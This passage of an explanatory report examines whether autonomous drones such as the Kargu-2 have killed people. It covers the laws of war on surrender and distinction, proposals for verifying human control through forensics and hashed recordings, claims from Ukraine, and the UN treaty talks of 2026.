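Kallenborn's original claim is the fourth, which requires both an autonomous attack and a death. The headlines about drones that "attacked humans" depend only on the third. Franke's objection refutes the first two claims and leaves the third and fourth unproven.

Reports from Ukraine have since produced a competing candidate for the fourth claim. New Scientist, whose 2021 headline had suggested a possible first in Libya, published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) about a test in 2024. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, writes that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, "probably for the first time". The source, a Ukrainian drone maker, again has an interest in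 the claim, but he asserts both that the drones selected their targets autonomously and that they killed people, which nobody with direct knowledge has done for Libya. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) goes a little further and calls the test, if confirmed, the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people, although much of the world's press had reported such a use of the Kargu-2 in the summer of 2021.

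## What does the case mean for the law, and could a ban be checked?

### Retreating fighters and the laws of war

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that legality depends on whether the drone could operate within the laws of war and whether its users followed them in the circumstances. He thought the press had focused on the wrong question by asking whether a robot had killed someone in Libya. Armies may want to know because the answer would show how well the drone works unsupervised, but it wouldn't settle whether anyone broke the law. Manual control doesn't prevent an operator from committing a war crime, and Nasu thought an attack without an operator could be lawful. The UN Panel accused nobody of using the Kargu-2 unlawfully, so his analysis concerns possible violations.

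Retreating fighters may regroup and fight again, and they remain lawful targets. A fighter gains protection once he surrenders or is too badly wounded or ill to defend himself. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off the attack if the target turns out not to be.

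Software trained on pictures of uniforms could recognise some soldiers, but many fighters in a civil war wear ordinary clothes, and a farmer holding a rifle to defend his land looks much like one of them. The Kargu-2 may not have had a label for soldiers, only one for humans. Calibre Defence, writing about a later Russian drone, considers armoured vehicles and howitzers quite recognisable, but thinks a drone could hardly identify soldiers in a civilian vehicle unless it had seen them get in.

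Nasu proposes restricting where the drone operates. If a commander sends it only to places where he expects no civilians, and has taken every feasible precaution to confirm this, the software doesn't need to tell a civilian from a fighter. This could work in open desert but is harder in a pursuit, because a fleeing convoy may drive into a town. After the civilian deaths in Qasr Bin Ghashir during the same retreat, commanders could not assume that the area was free of civilians.

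Even on a battlefield with no civilians, the drone might attack someone who is wounded or has surrendered. Nasu suggests that software could detect a fighter dropping his weapon, especially if it identifies targets by their weapons. But some fighters cannot get rid of their weapons, and a camera may not reveal that a man is unconscious or has internal injuries. Nasu writes that launching the drone while knowing it cannot spare such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which the law clearly forbids.

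Recognising surrender is the most serious legal problem for an autonomous attack of the kind the Panel's wording suggests. An operator watching the video can abort the dive if he sees raised hands, but without a data link the software would have to recognise the surrender itself. STM advertised that the drone could recognise a "vehicle" or a "person", categories that don't distinguish people who are surrendering from those who are not.

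### Should software be allowed to target people?

Nasu doesn't think the problem calls for a new treaty. The law already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, and commanders remain accountable for whatever they launch. He asks why an autonomous drone that picks out fighters would be less humane than artillery that shells a whole column. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recorded a similar argument in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. Supporters of such weapons, he wrote, want them compared with the soldiers who would otherwise decide, who also make mistakes. The comparison is fair, but Nasu assumes the drone is accurate, and the main evidence that the Kargu-2 was accurate in 2020 is STM's advertising.

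The Red Cross wanted a stricter rule. In its August 2021 statement, which Rešlová reprints, it asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and all those designed or used to attack people. It would allow others only with limits on their targets, area and duration, and with a human able to intervene. It argued that users have trouble anticipating what such a weapon will do. It also objected to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software, an objection that better accuracy would not remove.

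Under these rules, nobody could have set a Kargu-2 to search for people. An attack on a Pantsir air defence system might have been permissible, but only with human supervision, which the drone lacks if it has lost its data link. The Red Cross also suggested confining targets to objects that are military "by nature", which would exclude a civilian pick-up that becomes a target only when fighters use it. Such a ban is easier to apply than Nasu's case-by-case test because inspectors would not have to judge whether the software could recognise a wounded man. But it would also rule out an accurate attack on fighters in an empty desert, and the commander might then order an artillery barrage instead.

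Nasu doubts that a complete ban would last because he thinks weapons treaties work only when states share a political interest and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its benefits for them. One precedent for an early ban is the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. States adopted it before anyone had used the lasers in war, and 111 had joined it by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). But armies probably gave up little by renouncing those lasers, while a drone that keeps attacking when the enemy jams its radio is much more valuable to them.

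Campaigners treated the Libyan case as settled. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* claimed that the UN had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons there, and demanded negotiations on prohibitions and regulations. The campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, quoted the Panel's sentence but replaced its mention of piloted drones with an ellipsis. This gave critics an easy objection to the campaign's demand, even though the demand did not depend on whether autonomous weapons had been used in Libya.

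The commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, called for action without assuming that the drones had chosen their own targets. It doubted that they were killer robots, partly because programming a weapon for a mission is a form of human control. The institute was worried because someone had used such a drone even though it was probably unreliable. It expected the first users of autonomous weapons to be actors with little concern for collateral harm, not the rich and cautious states that lead in developing them. It also predicted that the drones would fail "constantly" in complex surroundings, but cited no failures from Libya. If operators chose the targets there, software errors would have mattered less. The commentary makes a stronger point about enforcement, which is that a rule that depends on the word "autonomy" is of little use if nobody can establish which weapons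 it covers.

### How could inspectors tell which mode a drone was in?

Inspectors can search for the centrifuges of a secret nuclear weapons programme, but a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is in autonomous mode. Inspecting the software in advance wouldn't help much either. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann points out that armies would consider such an inspection far too intrusive, and that they could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors had left.

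Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, therefore proposes checking after the event, mainly through drone forensics. Armies now use so many drones that many end up on the ground, where investigators can collect them. A drone's memory may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. The lack of any means of receiving commands is strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. An AI chip is weak evidence of autonomy, because a drone may use one only to steer towards a target that a person has chosen. Kallenborn considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence against autonomy. That holds for drones that recognise targets in images, but not for the Harpy, which was finding radars by itself long before such chips existed.

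He also suggests watching whether drones in battle react faster than any human could, or attack in numbers too large for operators to steer each one. But hundreds of drones could also be following preprogrammed routes. Intercepted orders, training and military doctrine could provide further clues. Kallenborn presents these only as partial solutions. Armies can encrypt a drone's memory or make it self-destruct, and investigators know much less about the components and software of military drones than about those of commercial ones.

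A Kargu-2 carries its radio and processor whether an operator controls it or it attacks autonomously, so investigators would need its software and log to tell which mode it was in. Those are hard to get from a drone that explodes when it attacks, and the wrecks most likely to survive intact are from drones that crashed or failed to explode.

Altmann's proposal, which he first made with Mark Gubrud in 2013, does not depend on finding a wreck. A treaty would require a responsible person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and each state would have to keep proof of it:

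1. The control station records the video the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records its own actions and their times.
2. Software computes a hash from each record. This is a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single bit of the record, and from which nobody can reconstruct the contents.
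3. The state keeps the recordings, and an international organisation collects only the codes, through inspections or a secure connection.
4. Months later, when the recordings are no longer of use to an enemy, the organisation asks for some of them, either at random or because it suspects a violation. It recomputes the codes and compares them with the ones it holds.

The station would also send its code to the weapon over the data link immediately after the attack, to show that the link had been working. A Kargu-2 couldn't receive the code because it destroys itself when it attacks. For such weapons, Altmann would have the drone send its record to the station just before the strike, but he says the rules for this still need working out. Jamming makes sending the record difficult. If the link fails after an operator marks a truck, the tracking software can finish the attack the operator chose,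 but the last part of the record never reaches the station. The incomplete record would look much like that of an autonomous attack.

The codes also prove only that nobody altered a recording afterwards, not that it shows the real attack or that the state recorded every attack. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to study cheating. Forensics could help with unrecorded attacks, because a wreck at the site of an attack for which the organisation holds no code would be good grounds for an investigation.

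### What evidence would have settled the Libyan case?

To show that a Kargu-2 selected a target in Libya, investigators would have had to link a particular drone to a particular attack and then establish whether a person or the drone selected the target. The Panel published very little evidence on either point.

| Evidence | What it could have shown | What the Panel published |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place of an attack, with witnesses, victims and fragments | Whether a Kargu-2 hit someone | Nothing for any Kargu-2 attack |
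| The software of a recovered drone | Whether it could attack without an operator's approval | A one-page infographic on the type of drone |
| That drone's flight log | Its mode, the state of the data link and any command to attack | Nothing |
| Recordings from the operator's tablet | Who selected the target | Nothing |
| Orders, training material or an operator's testimony | How soldiers normally used the drone | Nothing it linked to the Kargu-2 |

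Inspecting the software would have shown whether STM was right to deny that the drone could attack autonomously, but not whether operators had made every decision to strike, as Turkish military sources claimed. Only a log, a recording or a credible witness could have tested that claim. A readable log from one unexploded drone might have been enough to show that it had attempted an autonomous attack, but not that such an attack had killed anyone.

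Altmann's scheme would have needed the cooperation of the parties the Panel was investigating. Turkey had no reason to hand over recordings that would also have proved an illegal delivery. A treaty that relies on records would have to make somebody responsible for keeping them when a state gives its drones to an ally.

### Similar claims from Ukraine

In March 2022, a Russian KUB-BLA loitering munition lay unexploded on a street in Kyiv (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots*). Analysts identified it from photographs. The same month, Kallenborn (2022) wrote in *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?* that the analysts appeared to have spotted "a killer robot on the battlefield", because the munition's manufacturer reportedly offered autonomous target selection.

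In *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, wrote that the manufacturer's press release about artificial intelligence concerned drones for industry and farming and never mentioned the KUB-BLA. The announcement of the weapon itself mentioned target coordinates from a "payload targeting image", which could simply mean that an operator picks the target from the video. Allen also criticised news outlets for repeating a story from the magazine *WIRED* without its caveat that the drone's mode was unclear. Russia Matters later judged that the weapon's scarce and often ineffective use had not confirmed its supposed abilities. The advertising for the Kargu-2 was better evidence, because STM did claim that this drone could classify objects.

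In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of another Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U contains an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software. But operators can fly it by hand over a mobile phone network, according to UNITED24 Media, so nobody can tell from its components how it found a given target. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, wrote that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

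The best-documented claim concerns an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators examined its wreckage and that of drones from several other attacks. They believe they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence choose the final target, according to NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a Jetson Orin computer module and unencrypted object-recognition code. The forensic examination produced evidence even though the drone had reportedly exploded, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

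This is far better evidence than anyone has published about Libya. It includes a date, a place, three known deaths and a wreck with readable software. But the claim comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war, and code is better evidence of what a drone could look for than of whether a person or the drone chose the target on a particular flight. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, presents the claim as fact, while NTB's headline attributes it to Ukraine.

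The Ukrainian developer's claim about a test near Bakhmut in 2024 has weaker support. Сизов (2026) reports in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* that the drones lost contact with their operators on entering the area, and that people later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. This is consistent with the developer's account, but other weapons could have caused the same damage in an active war zone.

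### The treaty talks at the end of 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

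日本時事新聞 explains that the report's working definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. The definition would therefore cover a Kargu-2 searching for any vehicle, but not one flying to strike a chosen target at a chosen time. The experts want states to keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. Each state would apply these measures to its own forces. The Red Cross complained that the group had agreed on no prohibitions, even though a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support.

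On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The General Assembly decides by majority, but the convention's review conference in Geneva in November could not decide that way. About 100 countries there supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its president said that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

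The experts will now write the document itself and recommend by 2028 whether states should adopt it as a protocol, which would bind only the states that joined it. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had wanted a draft protocol in 2027. The United States had proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029.

UNIDIR hoped in 2021 that the Libyan case would inform the convention's review that December. Press coverage of the talks five years later does not mention any government citing it. Farge names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as the conflicts causing alarm, and neither AFP nor 日本時事新聞 mentions Libya. A delegate may still have raised the Kargu-2 in a speech that reporters did not cover.
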